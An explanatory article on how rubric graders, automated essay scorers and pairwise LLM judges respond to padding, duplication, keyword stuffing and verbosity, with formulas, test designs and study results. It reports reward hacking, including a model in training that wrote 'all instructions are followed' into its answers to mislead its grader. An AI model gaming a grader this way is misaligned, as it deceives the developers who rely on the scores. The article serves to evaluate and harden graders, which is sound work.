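# Padding, verbosity and keyword stuffing as tests of rubric graders

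## How a rubric grader scores an answer, and what added text should do to the score

A rubric grader is a language model that scores an answer against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines these verdicts into one score. AI developers use the scores to rank models on open-ended questions and, increasingly, as a training reward, the quantity that a model learns to increase.

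Both uses assume that a higher score means a better answer. An easy way to test that assumption is to take an answer the grader has already scored, add text that contributes nothing to it, and grade it again. The added text may be a few sentences on another subject, a second copy of the answer, or phrases copied from the criteria. Researchers have run many versions of this experiment, and their results conflict. Understanding how the grader produces a score, and how the added text should affect it, resolves some of the conflict.

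### Why developers use rubrics, and why errors matter more in training

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer by comparing the final number with a key or by running the code against tests. No such check exists for medical advice or literary criticism. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed rubrics as a middle way between automatic checks and models trained on human preferences, which tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. For each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, a language model guided by a reference answer wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, and a smaller model then graded answers against them.

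Rubric graders tend to err more often by accepting a criterion than by rejecting one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of three stronger models. On 1,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model from OpenAI, accepted a criterion that the panel rejected in 10.3% of verdicts and rejected one that the panel accepted in 6.8%. On science prompts, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. GPT-5 disagreed with the panel much less often, with figures of 4.4% and 3.0% on the medical prompts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude that rubric graders err mostly by accepting.

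On a leaderboard such errors distort a ranking. In training they can do more damage, because a model can learn to cause them. The usual training methods sample several answers to the same prompt, score them all, and reinforce the ones that beat the group's average. Gupta and Joshi show what this does to errors in the simplest case, where an answer is either right (r = 1) or wrong (r = 0). Let a be the chance that the grader rewards a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. If nothing else about the answer affects these chances, then

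expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

Subtracting the group average removes the constant a and leaves the true signal, shrunk by the factor 1 − a − b. A grader that is equally lenient towards every wrong answer therefore mostly slows learning. But if the grader is lenient only towards answers with a particular feature, such as a trailing paragraph of filler, subtracting the average does not remove that leniency. Answers with the filler score higher than the others in their group, so training makes filler more common.

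Controlled experiments support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write code, partly because a set of unit tests resembles a set of rubric criteria. When they inverted every test result for a random share of prompts, up to 20%, a model's final performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training, though their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used an arithmetic checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With "Certainly" as the word, the model improved for a while and then stalled. With "python", it learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the checker's error rate was low at the start. Models did not learn to use every trigger, and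 rare ones that tended to accompany wrong answers disappeared during training. But any model can produce padding, so a grader that rewards it is a poor choice of reward.

### The formula, and two kinds of criterion

Write wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and vⱼ for the grader's verdict on it, 1 if met and 0 if not. The score is then

S = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ

that is, the weight of the criteria that the grader marks as met, divided by the total weight. The result lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues gave an "essential" criterion a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3.

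Most criteria are presence-based, meaning they give credit when the answer contains something, such as a fact, a warning or a step in an argument. An absence-based criterion gives credit when the answer is free of a fault, such as an error or irrelevant material. Rubric writers handle faults in two ways. Gunjal and colleagues phrase the criterion positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer without misinformation earns the criterion's weight of 0.9. Mahmoud and colleagues allow negative weights on undesirable properties, and their formula adds the weight's absolute value when the property is missing. In both cases v = 1 means the answer is free of the fault, and the formula above needs no change.

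Some rubric graders give one overall rating instead of judging each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues also tried this method, giving the grader the whole rubric at once, and it produced somewhat better models in their training runs. But without separate verdicts, nobody can tell which criterion was affected when padding raises the rating.

### Padding, verbosity and keyword stuffing

A rubric for the question "Why does bread rise?" might have four equally weighted criteria. The answer should state (1) that the gas in the dough is carbon dioxide, (2) that yeast makes the gas from sugar, (3) that gluten traps the gas, and (4) that the oven's heat makes the gas expand. A short answer that states only (1) and (2) scores 0.5. The examples below alter this answer in three ways.

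| Version | Text | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. | 1, 2 |
| Padding | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The Danube flows through ten countries. Lighthouses once burned whale oil. | 1, 2 |
| Verbosity | The yeast in the dough feeds on the sugars that the dough contains and, in the course of feeding on them, gives off a gas, which is carbon dioxide. | 1, 2 |
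| Keyword stuffing | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Gluten and the heat of the oven also play an important part. | 1, 2 |

Padding is text that adds nothing to the answer. A second copy of the yeast sentence would also be padding. Verbosity is the same content in more words. Keyword stuffing adds terms from the criteria without the content the criteria require. For example, the last version mentions gluten and heat but explains neither.

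All three additions should leave the score at 0.5, but they test a grader in different ways. The whale oil is unrelated to any criterion. The sentence about gluten shares a topic with two criteria, so a grader that matches topics instead of claims will give false credit, marking a criterion as met when the answer does not meet it. Resistance to keyword stuffing is one reason to use a rubric. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant review that must use "delicious" at least five times. A rule that counts the word accepts meaningless repetition, while a rubric can ask for an informative and coherent review. Whether the rubric prevents keyword stuffing in practice depends on the grader that applies it.

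### "Must not rise" and "should fall"

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applies software-style testing to language models and distinguishes two kinds of test. In an invariance test, changing the input should not change the output. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a particular direction. Testing a grader with added text draws on both, because the score must not rise and many people think it should fall.

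If a grader makes no errors, adding text that contributes nothing to an answer can never raise its score under any rubric. Such text neither supplies a missing fact nor removes one already there, so verdicts on presence-based criteria stay the same. It can change verdicts only on absence-based criteria, and only for the worse. If adding such text raises a real grader's scores on average by more than chance variation would explain, the grader is at fault.

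The bread rubric has no criterion against irrelevant material, so the flawless grader gives the Danube version exactly 0.5, even though a reader would call that answer worse. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu) treats irrelevant sentences as damage to an answer, alongside deletions and reversed statements, and its lay summary says that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever an answer is damaged. That is a fair demand on the grader and the rubric together, but it is too strong for the grader alone, because a grader that deducts points for something the rubric never mentions is no longer following the rubric.

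*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates rubric faults from grader faults for this reason, and its nine rubric faults include missing criteria and "hackability". The gap is common, since presence-based criteria carry most of the weight in the rubrics that researchers have examined, but it can be closed. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which presents a benchmark and training method for instruction following, reports that its model wrote lines such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers to mislead the grader. The developers trained a better grader and added two criteria to every rubric. One asked whether the response was clean, without artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and the other asked whether it was complete. The paper reports that these changes solved the problem in its experiments.

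### How much the score should move

The formula gives a direct way to predict what an addition will do. Sort the criteria by the grader's verdicts on the original answer. Let U be the total weight of the unmet criteria, M the total weight of the met ones, and W = U + M. After the addition, each unmet criterion has some chance f of turning into a met one. Since the new text contributes nothing, every such change is false credit. Each met criterion has some chance l of being lost. On average the score gains U × f from the unmet criteria and loses M × l from the met ones, so

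expected change in S = (U × f − M × l) / W

If the chances differ between criteria, each criterion's weight is multiplied by its own chance, and the results are added as before. Criteria with larger weights then affect the total most, which is a problem when the weights are wrong. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the requirements that a simulated expert panel judged less essential.

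In a hypothetical rubric of ten equal criteria, an answer that meets four scores 0.40. If padding leads the grader to credit 10% of the unmet criteria and deny credit for 1% of the met ones, the expected change is (6 × 0.10 − 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.056. The expected score rises to about 0.46, although the answer still meets only four criteria.

Poor answers gain the most from padding because they have more unmet criteria that could flip to met. At the same rates, an answer that meets one criterion in ten gains 0.089, while one that meets nine gains 0.001. Padding both answers would narrow the gap between them from 0.80 to about 0.71. Padding has no net effect when the met share of the weight equals f / (f + l), here about 91%. Two studies can therefore use the same grader and the same padding but report different effects because one started from better answers.

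If we add an eleventh criterion of equal weight, for conciseness, which the original answer meets and the padded answer fails with probability 0.8, the expected change becomes (0.60 − 0.04 − 0.80) / 11, or about −0.022. The padded answer now scores lower on average, even though the grader gives the same false credit on the other ten criteria. A conciseness criterion with only 0.7 times the weight of the others would be enough to cancel the gain. A lower total therefore does not show that the grader gives no false credit. This matters if the grader will be used for training, because a model might learn to get the false credit by adding a sentence too short to lose the conciseness point.

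Adding the new criterion could change the verdicts on the other ten, though the calculation assumes it doesn't. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes tests for this, which check whether the verdict on a criterion changes when it is graded alongside others instead of alone, when the order is shuffled, or when criteria from unrelated conversations are mixed in.

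### The paired test

To estimate f and l, an experimenter grades the same answer with and without the added text and compares the verdicts. This holds the answer's original content fixed, which comparing long and short answers from an existing collection does not. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for example, fuller answers were longer because they covered more of the criteria. The median correlation between length and score within a question was therefore between +0.60 and +0.74 for each of six graders, even though this was not evidence that they rewarded length itself. The rubric must also keep the same criteria in the same order, or interference between criteria would be mistaken for an effect of the padding.

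The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of criterion verdicts that change when text is added to an otherwise unchanged answer. Flips are best counted separately in each direction, because the overall rate is a poor guide to the change in score. In the ten-criterion example, if the rates are 0.10 for false credit and 0.01 for lost credit, 6.4% of verdicts flip and the score rises by 0.056. If the rates are 0.04 and 0.10, the same share of verdicts flips, but the score falls by 0.016.

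Some verdicts change even when the answer doesn't, so the test needs repeated gradings of identical text. Published figures for this noise are low when criteria are narrow and self-contained. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five gradings of the same responses agreed unanimously on 99.2% of 510 criteria. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also used five gradings, and reports that verdicts differed on 2% of criteria when a strong model had written the rubric and on 9% when a weaker one had. When one or two of five gradings differ from the rest, 4 or 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, so the 2% and 9% correspond to roughly 1% and 4–5% of verdicts changing from one grading to the next. Regrading alone could therefore produce about the hypothetical loss rate of 0.01, but a false-credit rate of 0.10 is well above this noise.

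A grader may also have a low flip rate because it hardly responds to anything. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should reverse every verdict. The verdict changed 16.8% of the time for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of the time for answers written by LLaMA, both openly available models. Such a grader could easily pass a padding test, so the test needs a control in which the added text has real content. For the bread answer, this could be "Gluten in the dough traps the gas", which should raise the score from 0.5 to 0.75.

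*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) includes a control of this kind for models that compare two answers. In 50 pairs, the longer answer expanded the shorter one without adding facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that responds only to length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that responds to quality would choose it only where the shorter answer had lost content.

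*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) combines most of these checks in one open-source tool. It includes longer and shorter rewrites that should leave the score unchanged, rewrites that break the rubric and should change the score, and repeated gradings of identical text. Its trials used ten answers from each of three benchmarks and sixteen from a fourth, which is enough to detect only large effects. In the ten-criterion example, the change in a single answer's score has a standard deviation of about 0.076 if criteria flip independently, which is larger than the average gain of 0.056. The standard error of that gain is 0.024 with ten answers and 0.008 with a hundred. If verdicts on the same answer tend to flip together, the test needs even more answers.

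## Repeated paragraphs and stock sentences in automated essay scoring

Testing companies studied padding long before anyone used a language model as a grader. Automated essay scoring, in which a program predicts the mark a trained human reader would give, dates from the 1960s, and critics have long suspected that students could raise their marks without writing better essays. In the early experiments, repeating paragraphs was among the most effective ways to do this, but in a 2026 experiment on a scorer built around a language model, it lowered scores. The two scorers measure different things, which probably explains much of the difference.

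### Experts against e-rater

Around 2000, Educational Testing Service (ETS) was considering using a program called e-rater to score essays on the GRE, its graduate admissions test. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts how the program worked, including which cue words it looked for, and invited them to write some essays that it would score higher than they deserved and some that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, marked every essay on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6.

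Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) report in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* that 27 people submitted 63 essays. The writers predicted undeservedly high scores for 30 essays and were right about 26. They predicted undeservedly low scores for 24 and were right about only 10, so inflating a score was easier than lowering one.

In six of the 26 successes, the gap was only half a point. This is weak evidence, because the two readers gave identical marks to just 52% of the essays. But the gap was at least one point in the other 20, and three points or more in three of those. E-rater came within a point of the readers on about 65% of these essays. In another ETS study, which used ordinary GRE essays by prospective graduate students, it did so on 93%.

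The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. Some writers copied them exactly, while others reworded the first sentence, swapped a few key words and reordered the rest. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from NCTE, the US association of English teachers, describes other essays that received a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from humans. These essays used key phrases from the question, an early form of keyword stuffing, but agreed with it instead of analysing it.

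ETS added a filter for repetition. In *Stumping e-rater*, a later summary of the study, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters. This protects the test taker's final mark, but the underlying scoring formula may still reward the extra length. Researchers have since tested repetition on pairwise judges too, by giving them answers with a repeated list.

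### How a scorer comes to pay for length

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay scorer, distinguished the quality a tester cares about from the measurable quantity used in its place. A program in the 1960s could count how many of an essay's words were not on a list of common words, but it could not judge whether a word was apt. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that e-rater still worked this way fifty years later. It measured the sophistication of an essay's vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and its organisation and development by the number and average length of its discourse units, which are roughly its paragraphs.

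A regression then finds the weights on these quantities that best reproduce human marks on a large collection of real essays. In simplified form,

predicted mark = β₀ + β₁ × length + β₂ × word rarity + …

Students with more to say usually write more, so β₁ comes out positive even if no human reader gave marks for length. The formula predicts well as long as new essays resemble the ones it was fitted to. An essay pasted in twice does not resemble them, because its length has doubled with no added content, and its predicted mark rises by β₁ times the original length. If β₁ were 0.3 points per 100 words, a student could add 0.9 points to a 300-word essay by pasting in a second copy.

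Stock phrases work in the same way. Words such as "therefore" and "in conclusion" are common in well-organised essays, so a scorer that counts them will also reward a poorly organised essay that includes them. Human readers are harder to fool this way. Perelman recalls a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, described in 1983, whose readers noticed at once that all the writers had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

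Developers measure a scorer's agreement with human marks on essays from the same population as the training set. Length and quality are correlated in those essays, so the agreement doesn't reveal this weakness, which appears only when someone changes one without changing the other.

In 2014, Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, and three undergraduates created the BABEL generator, a program that turned one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS practice site for the GRE. None scored below 4, and 16 received the top mark of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. The generator normally wrote about 500 words, so Perelman reached that length by interleaving the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords.

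These results are strong evidence that an essay could earn a top mark from e-rater without meaning anything. They are weaker evidence about the effect of length, because the essays were also full of rare words and nobody had graded the same text at two lengths. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) responded for ETS with a method for detecting BABEL essays. Perelman objected that students could not take the generator into an examination but could learn to write at length and memorise long words. He added that the updated e-rater still gave the flagged essays moderate to high marks.

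### Duplication with a trained language model

The problem persisted when a language model replaced the hand-made measurements. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict human marks directly from the text. They trained it on 15,528 argumentative essays by American school pupils, each with a single overall mark from 1 to 6. On 10,356 further essays, the model agreed closely with human readers, with a weighted kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

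They then graded the test essays again with various additions. Adding a second copy of the essay raised the mark by 0.93 points on average, and adding a third brought the total gain to 1.28. When marks were rounded to whole numbers, nearly 80% of essays gained at least one point from one extra copy. With two extra copies, about half gained one point and 40% gained two.

This model was not explicitly instructed to measure length. It probably learned the same correlation that e-rater's regression used, although Ravindran and Choi did not test that explanation separately. It fits another of their results, that shuffling an essay's passages lowered the mark by only 0.06. The model therefore seems to have given little weight to how the parts of an essay fit together, and may score a second copy much like new material.

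Adding stock text lowered marks. Ten words typical of high-scoring essays, added at the end, lowered the mark by 0.09, and three grand but empty sentences about "undefined frameworks" lowered it by 0.05. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the model detected that the additions were out of place. But the three sentences total only 26 words, so a scorer that rewards length would give little credit for them. Adding an essay-length block of irrelevant prose would show whether the type or the amount of text made the difference.

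The gains also varied with essay quality. Middling essays gained most, although the formula for rubric scores would predict the largest gains for the weakest answers. One extra copy added 0.82 points to essays that human readers had marked 1, 1.04 to those marked 4, and 0.27 to those marked 6. The best essays had little room to rise. The weakest may have gained less than the middling ones because they were shorter, so a copy added fewer words.

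### Four additions to short answers

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran the duplication test on a differently designed scorer. It marks a situational judgement test, which describes a difficult situation and asks the student how to respond. In one of the 30 items, two friends, Kendra and Alex, are leading a group project and disagree about a strict schedule. The student must say how they could have worked better with the group. A high score requires evidence of collaboration, such as ways of managing differences and resolving conflict. Spelling, grammar and organisation are not supposed to count.

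The scorer first uses language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series to judge whether a response shows particular features, such as signs of collaboration. A regression then combines these judgments into a score from 1 to 5, using weights fitted to human ratings of 26,571 responses. A rubric grader works similarly, except that the rubric's author sets the weights. E-rater also used a regression to produce its score, but length was one of its inputs. In this scorer, length can affect the score only if it changes the language models' judgments.

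Walsh and Ivan took 545 responses from 318 students, added text to each and scored them again. One addition was a full copy of the response. Another was a sentence naming the skill that the item tested, such as "This question is designed to assess collaboration." A third retold the scenario. The last was a stock sentence in which the student promises to handle the situation respectfully, without confrontation or judgement.

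| Addition | Mean words | Mean score (SD) | Change in points | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 (1.17) | – | – |
| Full copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 (1.12) | −0.29 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.16) |
| Sentence naming the skill | 61.6 | 3.09 (1.15) | −0.02 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) |
| Restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 (1.14) | +0.01 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
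| Stock sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 (1.02) | +0.17 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |

The restatement made responses 77% longer but did not change the average score. The full copy lowered scores by 0.29 points, although it had raised them by nearly a point in Ravindran and Choi's experiment. Only the stock sentence, which added twelve words, raised scores.

Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, so that researchers can compare results from different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. In a paired design, each altered response is compared with its own original. Walsh and Ivan's published values are close to what this formula gives:

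d = (mean after − mean before) / average SD of the two sets of scores

For the stock sentence, d is 0.17 / 1.095, or about 0.16. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead, which can give a very different number. In Ravindran and Choi's experiment, one extra copy added 0.93 points and the changes had a standard deviation of only 0.3, so this method would give a d of about 3. If the marks themselves had a standard deviation of about one point, dividing by that would give about 0.9. It is therefore safer to compare the two experiments by the change in marks as a share of each scale's range. Duplication raised marks by 19% of the range in Ravindran and Choi's experiment and lowered them by 7% in the other.

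Walsh and Ivan wanted the 95% interval around d to be narrower than 0.2, and found through simulations that this would take at least 500 responses. When an effect is small, the standard error of d for n responses is approximately 1/√n, so the interval is about 3.92/√n wide. With 100 responses the width would be 0.39, too wide to distinguish an effect of 0.16 from zero. With 500 it is 0.175, and with 545 it is 0.168, in line with the intervals in the table. Even with this many responses, the experiment does not rule out an average gain of about a tenth of a point from the restatement.

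Walsh and Ivan also divided the score range into ten bins and drew up to two responses per bin for each item, so that very good and very bad responses were well represented. This helps show how the scorer behaves across the range, but the average change among ordinary test takers could be different.

Walsh and Ivan also give good evidence that the scorer responds to content. When they paired responses with the wrong question, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 if the new question tested a different skill, and to 2.38 if it tested the same skill. They do not report scoring the unaltered responses a second time, so the noise in individual scores is unknown. They also report changes only in total scores, where false credit on some features could cancel lost credit on others.

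Duplicating a response lowered its score, but by the standard the scorer's designers had set, the score should have stayed the same. A second copy removes none of the evidence of collaboration in the first, and the designers had decided that organisation should not count. Walsh and Ivan attribute the penalty to the loss of clarity, and many readers would agree that a response pasted in twice is worse. The error gives nobody a reason to pad, but it suggests that something outside the intended features affects the score.

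### Keywords, and whether the stock sentence is padding

The sentence naming the skill is a mild test of keyword stuffing, because it adds the word "collaboration" to a response being scored for collaboration. It had no measurable effect on the average score. A scorer that only matched words would probably have raised the score.

The test is mild for two reasons. The sentence comments on the question without saying what anyone would do, so a language model can easily ignore it. It also names only the general skill, while the scorer checks for more specific features. A student who knew those features could write sentences that sounded like evidence for them, which would be much closer to stuffing an answer with the wording of the criteria.

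The stock sentence comes closer to that. Walsh and Ivan list it among their "meaningless" additions, yet they also say that it introduces meaningful text, and they attribute the higher scores to the new information in it. Both descriptions are defensible. The sentence states an intention to be respectful, which is relevant in a test of personal skills. But anyone can memorise it and attach it to any of the 30 items, so it is very weak evidence about the student. In the item about Kendra and Alex, it doesn't answer the question, which is what two other people should have done.

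Whether the gain of 0.17 points is false credit depends on the feature that produced it. If the feature is a stated intention to treat others with respect, the sentence earns the credit, however little effort it took to write, and the fault would lie in the choice of feature. If the feature is a way of resolving the conflict, the credit is false because the sentence offers none. Walsh and Ivan do not publish the changes in individual features, so outsiders cannot tell which one produced the gain.

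In the wrong-question experiment, responses written for a different scenario scored 0.69 points more when the two questions tested the same skill than when they did not, although neither group answered the question asked. The scorer evidently gives some credit for generally good behaviour unrelated to the scenario, so a stock sentence about respect could earn credit too.

The stock sentence probably raised the scores of weak responses most, since the average rose while the standard deviation fell to 1.02. The standard deviation was 1.14 and 1.15 for the two additions that had no effect on the average. False credit on unmet criteria would produce this pattern, but so would correct credit for a newly stated intention, since the best responses had probably shown respect already.

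Walsh and Ivan used only the automated scorer on the altered responses. Human ratings would help, though even human raters have trouble with memorised text. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied essays from the Pearson Test of English, a high-stakes language test. They found that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt when they first see it, and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words in many other essays. A human or automated grader that sees only one answer at a time can't make that comparison.

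### How far the result travels

Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test, and they built the scorer they examined. They disclose this, and they report the stock sentence's effect even though it is unflattering. Still, they chose the additions, and the system is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily test others. Their result shows that a scorer based on a language model can resist duplication. It is weak evidence that such scorers generally do, and they caution that less capable models may behave differently.

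The responses were also very short. Even with its text duplicated, a response came to only about 107 words, so the repetition was easy for a language model to detect. Repetition may be harder to detect in a thousand-word answer, particularly if the writer rephrases it, as some of the experts did when they attacked e-rater. Ravindran and Choi's scorer also differed from this one in its model, its training, its essays and the qualities it was supposed to measure, so the contrast between the two results doesn't establish that either the larger language model or the separate feature step caused it.

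The sample of 545 responses gives a precise estimate for one stock sentence, but it is weak evidence about stock sentences in general. Other wordings might gain more or nothing, and Walsh and Ivan did not test several together. A student who wanted a higher score, or a model in training, would try more than one and, with enough attempts and some feedback, could keep whichever worked best.

Some test takers already use stock text. Samant and colleagues describe templates for the Pearson test that circulate online and consist of complete essays with gaps for the topic. Pearson built a detector that compares each response with a list of known templates and measures how much of the text is the test taker's own. On 106 responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the others. The detection rate declined steadily after the detector's release. Forums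 and influencers were telling students that the "algorithm had changed", and students had moved to new templates. Each update brought a jump in detections, followed by another decline.

Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly warn students that a template alone will not earn a high score, and tell them to write about the actual question in correct English.

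## Verbosity bias in judges that compare two answers

The essay scorers marked each text separately. A pairwise judge is a language model that compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots and to label training data. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer answer more than its quality warrants. Longer answers are often better, so to measure this bias an experimenter needs a way to tell when they are not.

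### Repeated lists

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended questions. They chose 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. The judge compared the lengthened answer with the original and failed if it preferred the lengthened one. Some of the experts who attacked e-rater had used much the same method.

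Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). With so few answers, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 72–99% for the weaker judges and 1–28% for GPT-4, but they don't overlap.

As a control, Zheng and colleagues showed the judges two identical answers, and the judges always declared a tie. Identical text is easy to recognise, though. When the judges compared two similar answers from GPT-3.5 in both orders, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict only 23.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 46.2% of the time. A stricter control would replace the original list with a rephrased one of the same length, to show how often a judge prefers the rewritten answer when it isn't longer.

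### Errors in each direction

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers that differed naturally in length. A small model had written the answers to three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But Saito and colleagues point out that the longer blog posts may have been better.

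They therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two conversations with an AI assistant, and asked whether a judge's disagreements with those people leaned in one direction:

bias = P(judge disagrees | human preferred the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | human preferred the longer)

Suppose humans preferred the longer answer in 120 of 200 pairs, and the judge disagreed with them in 12 of those, a rate of 0.10. In the other 80 pairs, humans preferred the shorter answer and the judge disagreed in 32, a rate of 0.40. Although the judge agreed with humans on 78% of all pairs, its bias is the difference between the two rates, 0.30. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have a bias of 1, and one that chose at random would have a bias of 0 on average.

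GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A judge that ignored content and chose the longer answer 66% of the time would get about the same score as GPT-4. GPT-4 appears to do worse here than on repeated lists, but noticing that a list appears twice is easier than deciding whether a longer conversation is more helpful.

Saito and colleagues concede that their measure ignores how much the two answers differ in length. A judge might agree with humans often when the lengths are very different and rarely when they are close. It would still score about zero if this pattern were the same whether humans preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The researchers recommend also plotting agreement against the length difference.

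The measure can also be positive for an unbiased judge. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, the judge always picks the better answer, and human raters make random mistakes in 20% of pairs. Humans then prefer the longer answer in 62 pairs, and the judge disagrees with 6 of those choices. They prefer the shorter answer in the other 38, and the judge disagrees with 14. The judge's measured bias is therefore 14/38 − 6/62, or about 0.27. HH-RLHF has only one human choice per pair, and those choices favoured longer answers overall, so human mistakes could account for part of GPT-4's 0.328.

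### Expanded and truncated answers

An experimenter who builds the pairs does not need human choices to establish which answer is better. Soumik used the 50 expansion pairs and 25 truncation pairs described earlier. Expansion added words but no new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. Truncation cut complete answers short, from an average of 485 words to 182.

For the expansion pairs, the bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. Ties count towards neither share. For the truncation pairs, accuracy is the share in which the judge picks the complete answer.

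| Judge | Expansion bias, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, general rubric and both orders | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

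A test for verbosity bias needs both kinds of pair. High accuracy on truncation pairs could come from favoring longer answers or more complete ones, and expansion pairs separate the two. A score near zero on expansion pairs could also come from a judge that can't tell the answers apart, and a negative score from one that favors short answers, but both judges would do badly on truncation pairs.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o and Claude showed little or no preference for expanded answers and nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, as a judge that rewards completeness would. Soumik concludes that the other three judges favour length regardless of quality, but the data don't establish this. Their expansion scores do show a preference for length, but the longer answer in each truncation pair is also the better one, so high accuracy on those pairs can't show how much weight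 they give to quality. Measuring how a judge trades quality for length requires pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

The expansion scores are also imprecise. With 50 pairs and few ties, the 95% interval is about ±0.25 to ±0.28. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly above zero, Flash's is borderline, and those for GPT-4o and Claude could reflect no bias or a modest bias in either direction. One summary claim in the paper is that all five judges leaned towards conciseness, which contradicts the paper's figures.

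Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, but 16 of the 50 were shorter than the original answers. Soumik kept these pairs and counted preferences for whichever answer was actually longer. In those 16 pairs, the longer answer is the original, and a judge could have had good reason to prefer it because the rewrite may have lost content.

The prompt had a large effect. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's became slightly positive. Adding a rubric and judging each pair in both orders did not remove the bias. That rubric asked about accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and elaboration can easily look like completeness or depth. The result is weaker evidence about rubrics that list the specific points an answer must make, such as those for exam answers, where length alone does not seem to raise scores.

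### Filler and elaboration

Soumik tested judges between April and June 2025, so those models are now old. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen judges, including some much newer ones. They built answers to factual questions from a fixed number of true and false statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus false ones. Each answer was either terse or elaborated with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content.

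GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A judge can therefore pass a padding test and still have a strong verbosity bias, because it rewards answers that look substantial.

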